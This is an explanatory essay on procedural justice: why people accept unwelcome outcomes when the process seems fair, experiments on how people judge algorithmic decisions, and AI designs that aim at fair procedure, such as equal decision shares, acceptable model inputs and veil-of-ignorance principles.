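Even a plan that wins a vote leaves some people with a result they did not want. Courts face the same difficulty because, as *The Role of Perceived Injustice in Defendants' Evaluations of Their Courtroom Experience* points out, judges have to find some defendants guilty. Psychologists have therefore studied whether people accept a bad result more readily when they think the process was fair. They have found this "fair process effect" among litigants, taxpayers, employees and drivers stopped by the police.

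Some people want a fair process enough to give up time and money for it. In the 1980s New Jersey tried to speed up car-accident lawsuits worth up to $15,000 by sending them to a short, non-binding arbitration hearing. According to *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005), officials expected the hearings to replace slow trials. But few of these cases had ever gone to trial, so the hearings mostly replaced private settlements, which fell from 92% to 45%. In surveys, litigants rated telling their side of the story as more important than winning or keeping costs down. Cases took longer to finish because many people preferred a hearing to a quick settlement.

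### Control, voice and respect

The research began with the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker, whose 1975 book *Procedural Justice* distinguished control over the process from control over the decision. People have process control when they can influence which evidence and arguments the decision-maker hears, and decision control when they can shape the result. Four ways of settling a dispute give the parties different amounts of each.

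| Procedure | Control over the process | Control over the decision |
|--|--|--|
| Bargaining | Yes | Yes |
| Mediation | Some | Yes |
| Trial with an advocate for each side | Yes | No |
| Ruling by an official who investigates alone | No | No |

Thibaut and Walker described these kinds of procedure to American students without using words such as "lawyer" or "judge". A strong majority thought the trial with advocates was the fairest, even though the parties don't control its result. Later studies found the same in European countries whose courts rely on an investigating judge. In Asian countries, opinion tends to be split between this kind of trial and mediation. According to MacCoun, people are less willing to hand over the decision when they have strong bargaining power or want to protect a continuing relationship. Flatmates often want to stay on good terms, which may be why they would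 rather argue about a rota themselves than take it to an arbitrator.

Thibaut and Walker believed that people want process control because it improves their chances of a good result. Gerald Leventhal proposed a broader set of criteria for fair procedures in 1980. *Perceptions of Algorithmic Criteria* (Morse, Teodorescu and Bart, 2024) lists them as consistency, accuracy, ethics, representation of the people affected, suppression of bias and a way to correct mistakes. Software can do well on some of these and badly on others. England's grading model was consistent, since it applied one formula to most classes in the country, but students had little chance to correct a grade.

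Lind and Tyler argued in a 1988 book that people also care about a process because they infer from it where they stand in a group. An official who listens and is polite shows people that they matter, even if the decision goes against them. MacCoun cites supporting studies in which the process mattered more to people who identified strongly with the group, and less to people who felt attached to a minority within it but not to the group as a whole. A citywide consultation might therefore do least to make an unwelcome plan acceptable to families who already feel they don't belong in the city.

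### Voice with and without influence

In an experiment published in 1990, Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley found evidence that people value having a say for reasons beyond getting a better result. An experimenter set students a work goal. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter fixed the goal, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand gave the highest fairness ratings, but those who spoke when it was too late to change anything still gave higher ratings than those who had no say.

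People may not even need to speak to see a procedure as fairer. *Action or opportunity* describes a laboratory experiment with 100 undergraduates in which having the opportunity to speak predicted how fair they thought the procedure was, while speaking did not. A public meeting might therefore make a planning process seem fairer even to residents who don't speak at it.

Voice can also backfire. In experiments in the 1970s, Robert Folger and colleagues found that people who had a say and still got a poor share could be less satisfied than people who had no say. Researchers call this the frustration effect. Learning that other people also consider the result unfair can weaken or reverse the benefit of voice. Boston's parents were in a similar position. The district had asked for their views, and within days of the announcement they could read a petition signed by thousands of people who were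 just as angry.

People also notice when decision-makers aren't listening. MacCoun mentions a strip-club owner in Los Angeles who lost a case before the city council after its members visibly ignored his lawyer's presentation. An appeal court ruled that citizens have a right to courteous treatment.

Knowing what others received may also weaken the fair process effect. Kees van den Bos and colleagues found in 1997 that people judged their own result by the fairness of the procedure mainly when they did not know what others had received. Much of the evidence for the effect comes from court cases, and people who settle a lawsuit seldom know what similar people got. The effect could be weaker for a school timetable, because parents can look up the new hours of every school in the city.

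### Explaining an algorithm's division and letting people change it

Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, tested explanation and outcome control, which is the power to change a decision after someone has proposed it. They had 71 people, in 23 groups, use the Spliddit website to divide snacks and drinks that they could keep. Participants first saw only who got what. Then they saw an explanation of the algorithm and a table of how many points everyone had put on each item. Finally, they could move items around on their own screens and discuss changes as a group. They rated fairness on a seven-point scale after each stage, with these averages across all participants:

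| Stage | Own share | Group's result |
|--|--|--|
| Result only | 5.38 | 4.79 |
| After the explanation | 5.19 | 5.04 |
| After adjustment and discussion | 6.00 | 5.92 |

The explanation had little effect on average because it pleased some people and upset others. The average rating fell from 6.50 to 5.89 among those who had first called their own share fair, and rose from 3.56 to 4.04 among the rest. Some of this would probably have happened without an explanation, since people who give an extreme rating tend to give a more moderate one next time. But the interviews show that the table changed some people's minds. One woman had wondered whether her partner had let her have most of the items because she was a woman, and then saw that he wanted only a few kinds. Others were content until they learned that someone in their group had received a third as many points as they had.

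The explanation also led twelve participants to conclude that a bad result was the fault of whoever had entered the points. One of them said that "if you feel it's unfair, that's your fault." This view favors the algorithm's designer, but people can enter misleading numbers because the form is confusing.

Ratings rose after the last stage even though only 22% of the groups changed anything. Seventeen participants said they had tried other divisions and realised there was no better one. The discussion also revealed reasons that points could not express, such as one participant wanting a particular item for her flight. But the points also constrained the discussion. In one group, a participant offered an item to someone who wanted it more, and a third person objected that this would lower the giver's score. The giver did not mind, but the group left the division unchanged.

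Lee and colleagues took every group through the stages in the same order and had no comparison group, so they cannot separate the effect of control from the effects of time or of answering the same questions three times. The last stage also let groups make changes and talk face to face at the same time. In Lee and Baykal's earlier kitchen study, groups that divided chores by talking gave equally high ratings without an algorithm. It is also unclear how to give a whole city this kind of control. San Francisco let officials explore alternative timetables, but a family that moved its own school to 8.40 would affect the buses of several others.

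### How much human involvement do people want?

People affected by large plans usually have no control over the result, so researchers have also tested features that are easier to provide, such as having an official check the algorithm's work. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, asked 1,598 Americans to rate ways of deciding where to send police patrols, which students to admit to a school and where to settle refugees. Each participant read about the same randomly chosen level of human involvement in all three settings, and none learned what the decisions were.

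| Who decides | Fairness (1–7) | Perceived accuracy (1–7) |
|--|--|--|
| A person alone | 4.89 | 4.90 |
| A person who always does their own analysis as well as using the algorithm | 5.20 | 5.20 |
| A person who usually relies on the algorithm | 4.84 | 5.01 |
| The algorithm alone | 4.64 | 4.83 |

Participants rated the combination with the most human work as the fairest and full automation as the least fair. The difference was 0.56 points, roughly a third of a standard deviation, so the two groups' answers overlapped heavily. Even full automation scored above the scale's midpoint of 4.

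Participants preferred the thorough combination to a person working alone partly because they expected it to be more accurate. Their dislike of full automation was about as strong after the researchers adjusted for expected accuracy, so accuracy does not explain it. People may think a person should look at their case even if this does not improve the decision.

An official who usually follows the algorithm was rated about the same as a person who makes every decision alone. A planner could therefore roughly match the ratings of all-human decisions by having someone approve nearly everything the software proposes. This would give residents little protection, because an official who seldom examines cases will catch few mistakes.

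### Giving people a reason

Giving a reason for a decision can improve its fairness ratings more than having a human make it. *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) reports an experiment at a Max Planck Institute with 4,250 people, chosen to match the German population in age, gender and education. Participants read official letters about a daycare place, admission to a master's course and a refugee's request for a transfer. Half saw letters signed by a human, and half saw letters stating that the decision was fully automated.

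The researchers also randomly varied the reason in the letter. In the daycare case, the letter told a mother that the city had no bilingual place for her child. One version gave no reason, another said only that the city had followed the applicable regulations, and a third described the general rule for allocating places. Two more added details about her own case. The causal version said the daycare centres she had chosen were full, and the counterfactual version said she might have received an offer if she had considered centres further away.

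The table shows how much fairness ratings rose, on a seven-point scale, compared with a letter that gave no reason. The figures combine all three settings.

| Reason in the letter | Human decision | Automated decision |
|--|--|--|
| "Applicable regulations" | +0.39 | +0.30 |
| General rule | +0.34 | +0.48 |
| What could have changed the result | +0.74 | +1.10 |
| What caused the result | +0.82 | +1.22 |

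When no reason was given, participants rated automated decisions about 0.58 points lower than human ones. With an individual reason, the gap shrank to around 0.2. It was no longer statistically significant for refugees and university admissions, but it remained for daycare, at 0.26 or 0.36 points depending on the kind of reason. An automated letter that explained the cause scored about 0.64 points higher than a human letter with no explanation (1.22 − 0.58).

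Participants also gave higher ratings to letters that mentioned the regulations, although this gave the applicant no information. When a human made the decision, mentioning the regulations raised ratings about as much as stating the actual rule. So a rise in perceived fairness is weak evidence that an authority has become more open.

Individual reasons are harder to give for a timetable than for a daycare place, because each school's hours depend on those of many others. But the designer can fix one school's start at 8.30, run the optimiser again and tell the parents how many more buses the district would need or which schools would have to open earlier. However, nobody in this experiment had received such a letter themselves, and a parent facing a 7.15 start may be harder to persuade than someone reading about a stranger's daycare application.

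People may also prefer a reassurance they understand to a better safeguard they don't. Morse and colleagues showed 575 full-time workers a job advertisement from a company that used AI to screen applicants. Some read that the algorithm ignored characteristics such as race and gender. Others read that it selected black and white applicants at similar rates, or that it selected qualified black and white applicants at similar rates. Participants rated only the algorithm that ignored these characteristics higher on procedural fairness than one with no stated method, by 3.57 to 3.35 on a five-point scale.

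Yet ignoring race does not reliably prevent discrimination, because other data, such as an address, can reveal a person's race. Participants who read about the other two methods were not significantly more likely than the comparison group to recognise what those methods were for. A clearer explanation might have made the methods more popular.

### The pull of a favourable outcome

Most of these participants judged decisions about other people, or procedures whose results they did not know. In *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020) told 579 workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, that an algorithm had passed or failed them for a status that gives access to better-paid work. The researchers had actually assigned the results at random, which they revealed at the end.

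Workers who failed rated the process 1.03 points less fair on a seven-point scale than workers who passed. The researchers also varied the algorithm's stated error rates. In one version, it misjudged 10.7% of women and 2.6% of men, with similar gaps by age and race. In the other, the rates were nearly equal across groups. Ratings were 0.40 points lower for the unequal version. Workers' own results therefore affected their ratings more than twice as much as evidence of bias against whole groups did.

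The process made hardly any difference. Having staff consider each decision case by case raised ratings by 0.09, and publishing details of the algorithm lowered them by 0.15, but neither effect was statistically significant. This conflicts with Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's results on human involvement. The 95% confidence interval for staff review runs from about −0.13 to 0.31, so there may be a small benefit, but probably not one as large as 0.56. The comparison is rough because the studies used different questions and settings. One plausible reason for the conflict is that people focus on the process when it is all they know about, and focus on it less once they have their own result.

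Publishing details also made matters worse when the algorithm was biased. Openness gives people who distrust a system more to object to, as it did for some of the people dividing snacks.

To compare these effects, the next table expresses each one as a share of the distance between the lowest and highest possible ratings.

| Change | Share of the scale | Random assignment |
|--|--|--|
| Individual reason for an automated decision, instead of none | 18–20% | Yes |
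| Passing instead of failing | 17% | Yes |
| Discussing and adjusting a division (own share) | 14% | No |
| Thorough human analysis as well as an algorithm, instead of the algorithm alone | 9% | Yes |
| Equal instead of unequal error rates | 7% | Yes |
| Algorithm that ignores race and gender, instead of no stated method | 6% | Yes |
| Mention of "applicable regulations" in an automated letter, instead of no reason | 5% | Yes |
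| Staff review of each decision | 2%, not significant | Yes |

Of the process features covered here, giving people individual reasons has the strongest causal evidence, with the largest effect and the largest sample. In principle, it could offset the whole effect of failing, but the two estimates come from different experiments, and nobody has shown that a reason helps as much when the bad news is about the person receiving it. In San Francisco, parents who got their first choice of start time also differed from those who got their third by far more than any of these effects.

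A good process may do even less for people who are morally certain about the right answer. MacCoun describes experiments by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which people read about a criminal trial. A proper trial made the verdict seem fairer when the evidence was ambiguous, but people who had independent evidence that the defendant was innocent thought a conviction was unfair however well the court had behaved. Similarly, the district's 17 meetings are unlikely to change the mind of an organisation that considers a timetable unjust to poor families.

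### From ratings to behaviour

Most of these experiments measured only ratings, but a planner who needs to know whether a plan will survive has to predict what people will do. When Morse and colleagues asked whether people would apply for the job, the algorithm that ignored race and gender scored 2.97 out of 5, compared with 2.86 when no method was stated, a difference that was only borderline significant. Evidently, a process can seem fairer to people without much effect on what they plan to do.

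Research on courts has better data on behaviour. Lind and colleagues studied litigants in nine American states who could accept an arbitrator's award or reject it and go to trial, much as responders in the ultimatum game can refuse an offer. Acceptance had a standardised coefficient of 0.47 with the perceived fairness of the procedure and 0.20 with the size of the award, so it rose by about half a standard deviation for each standard deviation of perceived fairness, after allowing for the award. But the researchers did not randomly assign litigants to fair and unfair hearings, so some may have rated the hearing highly because they were already inclined to accept the award.

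People who accept a decision do not necessarily comply with it. Tom Tyler and Yuen Huo asked Californians about their encounters with police and courts, and found that how people perceived the process predicted whether they accepted the decision far better than it predicted whether they complied.

| Perception | Link with acceptance | Link with compliance |
|--|--|--|
| The authority was trustworthy | 0.46 | 0.12 |
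| The treatment was fair | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| The outcome was fair | 0.09 | 0.07 |

Tyler and Huo's explanation is that people may comply because they fear force or punishment, whatever they think of the decision. The same could be true of a school timetable. Families have to follow it once it takes effect, so a good process would matter most while they can still stop it.

Bad treatment can also provoke people to act. In a survey of 996 workers who had lost their jobs, whether they sued was more closely linked to how their employers had treated them at the end than to how much they could expect to win. Follow-up interviews four months later suggested that poor treatment had led to the lawsuits and was not just a complaint people made after deciding to sue. The researchers estimated that honest and respectful dismissals could have saved employers $13,200 per worker.

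The clearest causal evidence about behaviour comes from a 2010 experiment on voting by Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman. Players in groups of four played a prisoner's dilemma in pairs, in which each player earns more by defecting, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. The groups then voted on whether to fine anyone who defected against a cooperating partner. A computer randomly chose whether to count the votes or impose a rule regardless of them, and players learned which had happened.

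Players cooperated more under a fine that their group had chosen than under the same fine imposed by the computer. The difference remained among players who had voted the same way, so it seems to have come from how the rule was chosen, and not only from cooperative people voting for fines. Part of the reason may be that players could infer from a successful vote that others in their group wanted the fine and were therefore likely to cooperate.

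The fine gave everyone a chance to earn more, whereas many Boston families would have been worse off under the new timetable. The experiment is good evidence that people follow a useful rule more readily when they have chosen it themselves, but much weaker evidence that a vote would lead people to accept a plan that harms them.

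## How can an AI be made to aim at a fair procedure instead of a fair outcome?

Explanations, hearings and staff review change how people experience a decision, but they do not change the algorithm's objective. Boston's optimiser would have found the same timetable however the district had announced it. Some researchers have tried to put fair procedure into the objective, so that an AI looks for a decision in which everyone has a fair part, regardless of the benefits that result.

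The philosopher John Rawls gave a reason to aim at a fair procedure with his idea of pure procedural justice. Two people who share a cake have a standard for a fair result, equal slices, and can reach it by having one person cut and the other choose. Gamblers have no such standard, and whatever they end up with is fair because the bets were fair. Flatmates who cannot agree whether a rota should equalise hours or effort are more like the gamblers. A designer who aims at a fair outcome for them has to take a side, but one who aims at a fair procedure might find a way to treat them as equals.

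### An equal share of the decision

Caiata, Blair and Larson (2026), in *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits*, define a fair procedure mathematically. In their setting, an AI picks one option in each round for a whole group, such as the takeaway that three flatmates share every Friday. Each person gets a benefit between 0 and 1, which varies at random around a fixed average for that person and option. The AI doesn't know these averages at first and has to learn them by trying the options. Computer scientists call this a multi-agent multi-armed bandit, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits, whose payouts a gambler can learn only by playing.

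The AI's policy is a list of probabilities, one for each option. A person's decision share is the total probability that the policy assigns to their favourite option, or options if several are tied. A policy for *N* people is procedurally fair if it could result from giving each person 1/*N* of the probability and having them put all of it on their own favourites.

In one of the paper's examples, two people value option 1 at 1 and option 2 at 0, and a third person values option 1 at 0 and option 2 at 1. Each of three possible aims leads to a different policy in this case.

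| Aim | Option 1 | Option 2 | Benefit to each of the two | Benefit to the third | Total |
|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| Equal voice | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.67 |
| Equal outcomes | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Largest total | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

An AI trained to win votes, like Democratic AI, would also choose option 1 every time. Equal voice gives the third person more than a majority vote would, but not as much as equal outcomes would.

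Caiata and colleagues also score policies that fall short of the definition. The score is the total probability that people can claim for their favourites when each person can claim at most 1/*N*. Under the equal-outcomes policy, the two people who want option 1 could together claim up to 2/3 for it, but only 1/2 is available. The third person can claim 1/3 for option 2, so the score is 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6. Always choosing option 1 scores 2/3.

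When everyone has a single favourite, equal voice produces the same probabilities as drawing a name from a hat each round and letting that person choose. It doesn't account for how much people like their second choices. Caiata and colleagues defend this with the example of two children who both prefer the front seat of a car to the back right, and the back right to the back left. If one child always sits in the back right while the other alternates between the front and the back left, they may score equally well on a measure of outcomes, even though only one of them ever gets the front seat.

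### How the AI finds the policy

The AI looks for the policy with the largest product of decision shares:

maximise *β*₁ × *β*₂ × … × *β*ₙ

where *β*ᵢ is person *i*'s decision share and *n* is the number of people. In the example, if *p* is the probability of option 1, the product is *p* × *p* × (1 − *p*), which is largest at *p* = 2/3. Adding up the decision shares instead would give 1 + *p*, which is largest when the AI always chooses option 1. A product rules this out because it drops to zero as soon as one person's share does.

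*Fair Algorithms for Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits* (Hossain, Micha and Shah, 2021) had already used a product in this setting, but it multiplied people's benefits. Caiata and colleagues multiplied decision shares instead and proved that the resulting policy is always procedurally fair. At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one option to another cannot raise the product, so the sum of 1/*β*ᵢ over everyone who favours an option is the same for every option in use. In the example, the sum is 2 ÷ (2/3) = 3 for option 1 and 1 ÷ (1/3) = 3 for option 2. This sum always equals the size of the group, so the probability can be divided into equal personal shares.

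Maximizing the product also gives a sensible result when someone likes two options equally. Suppose one flatmate likes Thai food and pizza equally and another wants only pizza. Ordering each half the time meets the definition of procedural fairness, because the first flatmate can put their half of the decision on Thai food. But ordering pizza every time gives both flatmates a decision share of 1, so maximizing the product selects this policy.

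To learn who likes what, the AI tries each option once, then keeps a running average of how much each person benefits from each option, with a margin of error that shrinks as it collects more data. It counts an option among a person's possible favourites until the margins rule it out. In each round, the AI uses these possible favourites to find the policy with the largest product, then draws an option from that policy.

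Sometimes the AI picks an option at random instead, to keep learning about all of them. In round *t* it does this with probability *t*^−(1−*γ*), where the designer sets *γ* between 0 and 1. With *γ* = 0.7, which Caiata and colleagues used in a test, the probability is about 25% in round 100 and 3% in round 100,000. They prove that the average shortfall per round from the ideal policy shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows.

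### What a dissatisfied group could demand

A policy might give everybody a voice and still leave some members feeling that they could do better together. Caiata and colleagues rule this out with the procedural core, which adapts an idea from game theory. Each subgroup is entitled to a share of the probability that matches its share of the people, so two-thirds of the people are entitled to two-thirds of the probability. A policy is in the procedural core if no subgroup could use its share to give at least one of its members a larger decision share than the policy does without giving another member a smaller one.

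The equal-outcomes policy in the example is not in the procedural core, because the two people who want option 1 each have a decision share of 1/2 and could raise it to 2/3 by using their entitlement. Always choosing option 1 is not in the core either, because the third person could raise their share from 0 to 1/3. Under the equal-voice policy, nobody can raise their share by using their entitlement. Caiata and colleagues prove that the policy with the largest product is always in the core, and that every policy in the core is procedurally fair.

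An earlier version of the paper concluded that no set of people has an incentive to deviate from a procedurally fair policy. That is true only if people care about nothing except their decision shares. Suppose two flatmates disagree about Thai food and pizza but both like curry.

| | Thai | Pizza | Curry |
|--|--|--|--|
| Flatmate 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Flatmate 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |

The equal-voice policy alternates between Thai food and pizza, which gives each flatmate an average benefit of 0.5. It is not Pareto-efficient, because ordering curry every time would give each of them 0.9. Always ordering curry scores 0 for procedural fairness because curry is nobody's favourite, but the flatmates would probably abandon the equal-voice policy as soon as one of them mentioned curry.

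In the current version of their paper, Caiata and colleagues acknowledge that a coalition may prefer to compromise on a second choice. They deliberately rule this out by making influence non-transferable, so people cannot move their share of the probability to that choice. People value this option in real procedures such as bargaining and mediation, where they can trade a first choice for a better result. The kitchen groups who divided chores by talking made such trades and rated their results highly.

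### How often do the aims conflict?

Caiata and colleagues prove that no policy can guarantee both equal voice and equal outcomes, or both equal voice and the largest total. In their proof, one person benefits only from option 1, by an amount *M* that is less than 1, and everyone else benefits only from option 2, by 1 each. With three people and *M* = 0.5, equal voice means choosing option 1 a third of the time. Equal outcomes require choosing it two-thirds of the time, because the person who wants it gets half as much from it as each of the others gets from option 2, and the largest total requires never choosing it.

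To see how large such conflicts usually are, the researchers generated 7,776 artificial groups, each with two to ten people and two to ten options. They calculated the best policy for each of six aims and scored each policy on three measures, where 1 is the best possible score.

| Aim of the policy | Equal voice | Equal outcomes | Total benefit |
|--|--|--|--|
| Equal voice | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
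| Equal outcomes | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Largest total | 0.78 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Largest benefit for the worst-off person | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Largest product of benefits | 0.82 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Weighted total that favours the worse-off | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

On average, aiming for equal voice reduces total benefit only a little, while pursuing the other aims reduces equal voice considerably. The gap grows as people disagree more. When nearly everyone has the same ranking, aiming for equal voice and aiming for the largest total lead to almost the same policy.

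If two people both prefer an option but one enjoys it much more, an AI that minimises inequality may override their consensus and choose something they both like less.

These averages make equal voice look somewhat better than it is. In 648 of the groups, or one in twelve, everyone likes every option equally by design, so no policy can do badly. Many other groups have several tied favourites, which makes it easier to please everyone. The equality measure also barely distinguishes the policies. All of them score at least 0.97, probably because the measure squares differences that are already smaller than 1. The claim that equal voice offers the best balance of the three measures depends on counting equal voice itself as one of them.

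Caiata and colleagues also used real rankings from an online task in which people ordered four pictures by how many dots they contained. They sampled 50 of about 800 people and assigned a benefit of 0.9 to each person's first choice, 0.63 to the second, 0.37 to the third and 0.1 to the last. Equal voice scored 0.90 for total benefit. The policy with the largest total scored 0.38 for equal voice, because the picture it always chose was the favourite of only 19 of the 50 people. However, giving every guess a share of the decision makes less sense here than for a takeaway, because there is a correct answer to which picture has the fewest dots.

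### A large cost for a tiny preference

The averages also hide cases in which equal voice does real damage. Caiata and colleagues include one in their paper, but only to prove that maximising the product of benefits can lead outside the procedural core. Person 1 values option 1 at 1 and option 2 at 0.99. Person 2 values option 1 at 0 and option 2 at 1.

| Policy | Person 1 | Person 2 | Total |
|--|--|--|--|
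| Always option 2 | 0.99 | 1 | 1.99 |
| Equal voice (each option half the time) | 0.995 | 0.5 | 1.495 |

Equal voice gives person 1 an extra 0.005 and takes 0.5 from person 2, a hundred times as much. Person 1 hardly notices the difference between the options, yet equal voice leaves person 2 with nothing half the time.

Caiata and colleagues reply in general terms that "any inefficiency arising from preserving representation is not a defect". In their view, equal influence is valuable in itself, and a good second choice cannot make up for never having a say.

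But the reply works only if an equal division of influence is worth something beyond what the influence is worth to each person. Suppose that each person values every unit of decision share at *w*, on top of the benefits. Equal voice raises person 1's decision share from 0 to 0.5 and lowers person 2's from 1 to 0.5, so person 1 gains 0.5*w*, person 2 loses 0.5*w*, and the total loss is as large as before. That equal division has this further value is a moral claim, and someone who accepts it can still think that it doesn't justify a loss of 0.5.

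A better defence of equal voice is that it does not depend on how strongly people say they feel. An AI that maximises the product of benefits always chooses option 2 if both people are honest. If person 1 pretends that option 2 is worthless, the AI chooses each option half the time, as equal voice does. Spliddit's users also entered false numbers to get what they wanted. Under equal voice, a person with one favourite gains nothing by lying, because a false answer only moves their share of the decision to something they like less.

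The learning version of the algorithm would also take a long time to do this damage. It has to try option 1 often enough to establish that person 1 prefers it by 0.01, which would take more than a hundred million rounds with the settings from the dots test. Until then, the AI treats both options as person 1's favourites and, once it has learned what person 2 wants, nearly always chooses option 2.

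A designer could build in the same leniency deliberately by treating options as tied when they differ by less than some margin, say 0.05. This would protect person 2, but somebody would have to choose the margin. It would also trade a little representation for a better outcome, and Caiata and colleagues want to avoid such trades.

### Nobody has asked people whether equal voice is fair

Neither version of the paper tests whether people perceive these policies as fair. In the earlier version, Caiata and colleagues listed experiments with people as future work and wrote that "the ultimate test here lies in perception". The current version adds proofs and comparisons but still has no human participants.

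They rely instead on psychological research showing that people value having a say. One of their examples, from Lind and Tyler, is a woman who left court angry even though the judge had dismissed her traffic ticket, because he had never heard the evidence she had prepared. A decision share would not have given her a hearing, since nobody in the model speaks or listens. In Thibaut and Walker's terms, equal voice provides control over the decision, but much of the evidence on voice concerns control over the process, so that evidence supports the algorithm only indirectly.

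Earlier experiments have come close to testing it. In DeepMind's investment game, each rule's chance of being used equalled its share of the group's votes, so the policy was procedurally fair by this definition. But the players were asked about the two referees, not the lottery. In *Ruled by robots*, most participants preferred an algorithm that drew on many people's views over a single human, but they objected to divisions that followed no principle. Flatmates might likewise accept taking turns to have their favourite takeaway but dislike a lottery that sets rent by room size one month and by income the next.

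### Judging a model by what it uses

Another approach treats the choice of information as the procedure. Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues (2016), in *The Case for Process Fairness in Learning*, studied models that predict whether a criminal defendant will offend again. They define a model's process fairness as

|∩ *U*(*f*)| / |*U*|, taken over every input *f* that the model uses

where *U* is everyone the researchers asked and *U*(*f*) is the set of people who think it fair to use input *f*. The formula gives the share of people who consider every one of the model's inputs fair, so an objection to a single input is enough to lose someone's approval.

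They asked 100 online workers in the United States about nine inputs from court records in Broward County, Florida. They also asked whether the workers would still consider an input fair if it made the predictions more accurate, or if it made the model more likely to rate black people than white people as high-risk. These are the answers for six of the inputs.

| Input | Fair to use | Fair if more accurate | Fair if it increases the racial gap |
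|--|--|--|--|
| Number of prior offences | 95% | 93% | 83% |
| Description of the charge | 86% | 92% | 71% |
| Juvenile felonies | 74% | 80% | 61% |
| Age | 44% | 61% | 32% |
| Gender | 26% | 55% | 24% |
| Race | 21% | 42% | 17% |

The researchers built a model for each of the 512 (2⁹) possible combinations of nine inputs. The most accurate was right 68.1% of the time, but only 12% of people considered all its inputs fair. A model that used only prior offences was right 63.0% of the time, and 95% of people considered that input fair. A model with no inputs was right 55.6% of the time.

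Process fairness measures acceptance, so a designer can use it as *a*(*x*) in the constraint *a*(*x*) ≥ *t*. The most accurate model fails this constraint at any threshold above 12%. At thresholds up to 95%, the constraint lowers accuracy by at most five percentage points, because the prior-offences model always passes and a more accurate one might too.

In a follow-up, *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues (2018) had 200 workers judge each input and added records of New York police stops, with about 30 inputs. In both sets of data, models with widely accepted inputs also tended to have similar error rates for different groups. This need not happen elsewhere. Bian and You (2025) point out in *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations* that the remaining inputs can stand in for the ones a designer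 leaves out.

A single approval figure can also hide a political divide, and it depends on whom the designer asks. *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) reports an average fairness rating of 4.06 out of 7 for eight inputs to bail decisions, with lower ratings from left-leaning respondents than from right-leaning ones. Grgić-Hlača, Redmiles and colleagues also found considerable disagreement in their survey of 576 people, *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018).

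In *The Impact of Features Used by Algorithms on Perceptions of Fairness*, Estornell, Zhang and colleagues (2024) told 1,404 online workers that an algorithm had decided whether to hire them to label pictures of dogs. The researchers actually hired people at random. Some workers read that the algorithm used only their performance on a test, others that it also used their eyesight and age, and others that it used their parents' occupation and income as well.

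Workers who got the job hardly cared which inputs the algorithm used. Those who were turned down preferred algorithms with more inputs if they could see that these were more accurate. Without accuracy figures, they expressed no clear preference. However, when each worker could share a $1 bonus with the person who had supposedly chosen the algorithm, fewer of the rejected workers did so if the algorithm had used their parents' jobs and income. People seem to accept inputs they cannot control, such as eyesight, if they can see why these matter for the work.

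Designers can also let people write the rules. Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, gave 18 people without AI training a tool for judging a credit model. Participants could require, for example, that gender play no part or that being a foreign worker count for less than credit history. Each session took about 95 minutes, and researchers helped turn participants' ideas into formulas, so this method would be hard to use with a whole city.

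Even a model with acceptable inputs can weigh them differently for different people. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) describes two loan applicants who differ only in the group they belong to. The model approves both but counts debt more heavily against one. On this view, a fair procedure applies the same reasoning to everyone. Whether a model does this is hard to verify, because its builder can manipulate the usual tools for explaining its decisions to make a biased model look fair.

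Before England's results day in 2020, a survey about the inputs used to set grades could probably have shown that students objected to being graded partly on other people's results, even though nobody yet knew which grades would fall.

### Choosing principles that everyone could accept

A third approach uses a fair procedure to choose the AI's principles. It draws on contractualism, the view that rules are legitimate if the people subject to them could not reasonably reject them. Rawls proposed that people should choose principles from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their position in society, so they cannot favour themselves.

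*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (2023), by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, reports five studies with 2,508 participants. Participants chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help a group whose members started with different advantages. The assistant could either maximise the group's total or prioritise the worst-off. Participants who did not know their own position chose to prioritise the worst-off more often than those who knew it. They were also more likely to keep their choice after learning their position, even when changing it would have benefited them.

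This is useful evidence for a designer who worries that support will collapse once people see their own results. However, participants chose between two ready-made principles in a game, and the procedure covered only the choice of outcome, which the AI then pursued.

The veil of ignorance does not lead to equal voice in either of the paper's examples. In the group of three, someone who might turn out to be any member would get the highest average benefit by always choosing option 1 (2/3, compared with 5/9 under equal voice). Someone who wanted to protect the worst-off member would choose each option half the time, which gives everyone 0.5. In the group of two, always choosing option 2 is better by both standards, since its average is 0.995 and nobody gets less than 0.99.

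Caiata and colleagues cite contractualism in support of equal voice, but person 2 has a much stronger objection to losing 0.5 than person 1 has to losing 0.005. Person 1 could answer that having no influence is itself a serious objection. An experiment could test whether people behind a veil of ignorance would agree.

In *A matter of principle?* (2025), Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling argue that AI should be aligned with principles that come out of a fair process among the people it affects. They say it is not enough for an AI to follow its user's intentions or to be helpful, honest and harmless, because its actions also affect other people, who may have different values and are owed a justification. Their proposal gives the public a larger role than a decision share does, since people can argue about the principles as well as back a favourite. But it leaves open how to run such a process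 and what to do when it ends in disagreement.

These approaches use the word "procedure" for different things.

| Approach | What counts as the procedure | What the people affected contribute |
|--|--|--|
| Equal decision shares | How much control each person has over the option chosen | Their favourite options |
| Acceptable inputs | Which information the model uses | A judgement on each input |
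| Equal reasoning | Whether the model applies the same reasons to every group | Nothing directly |
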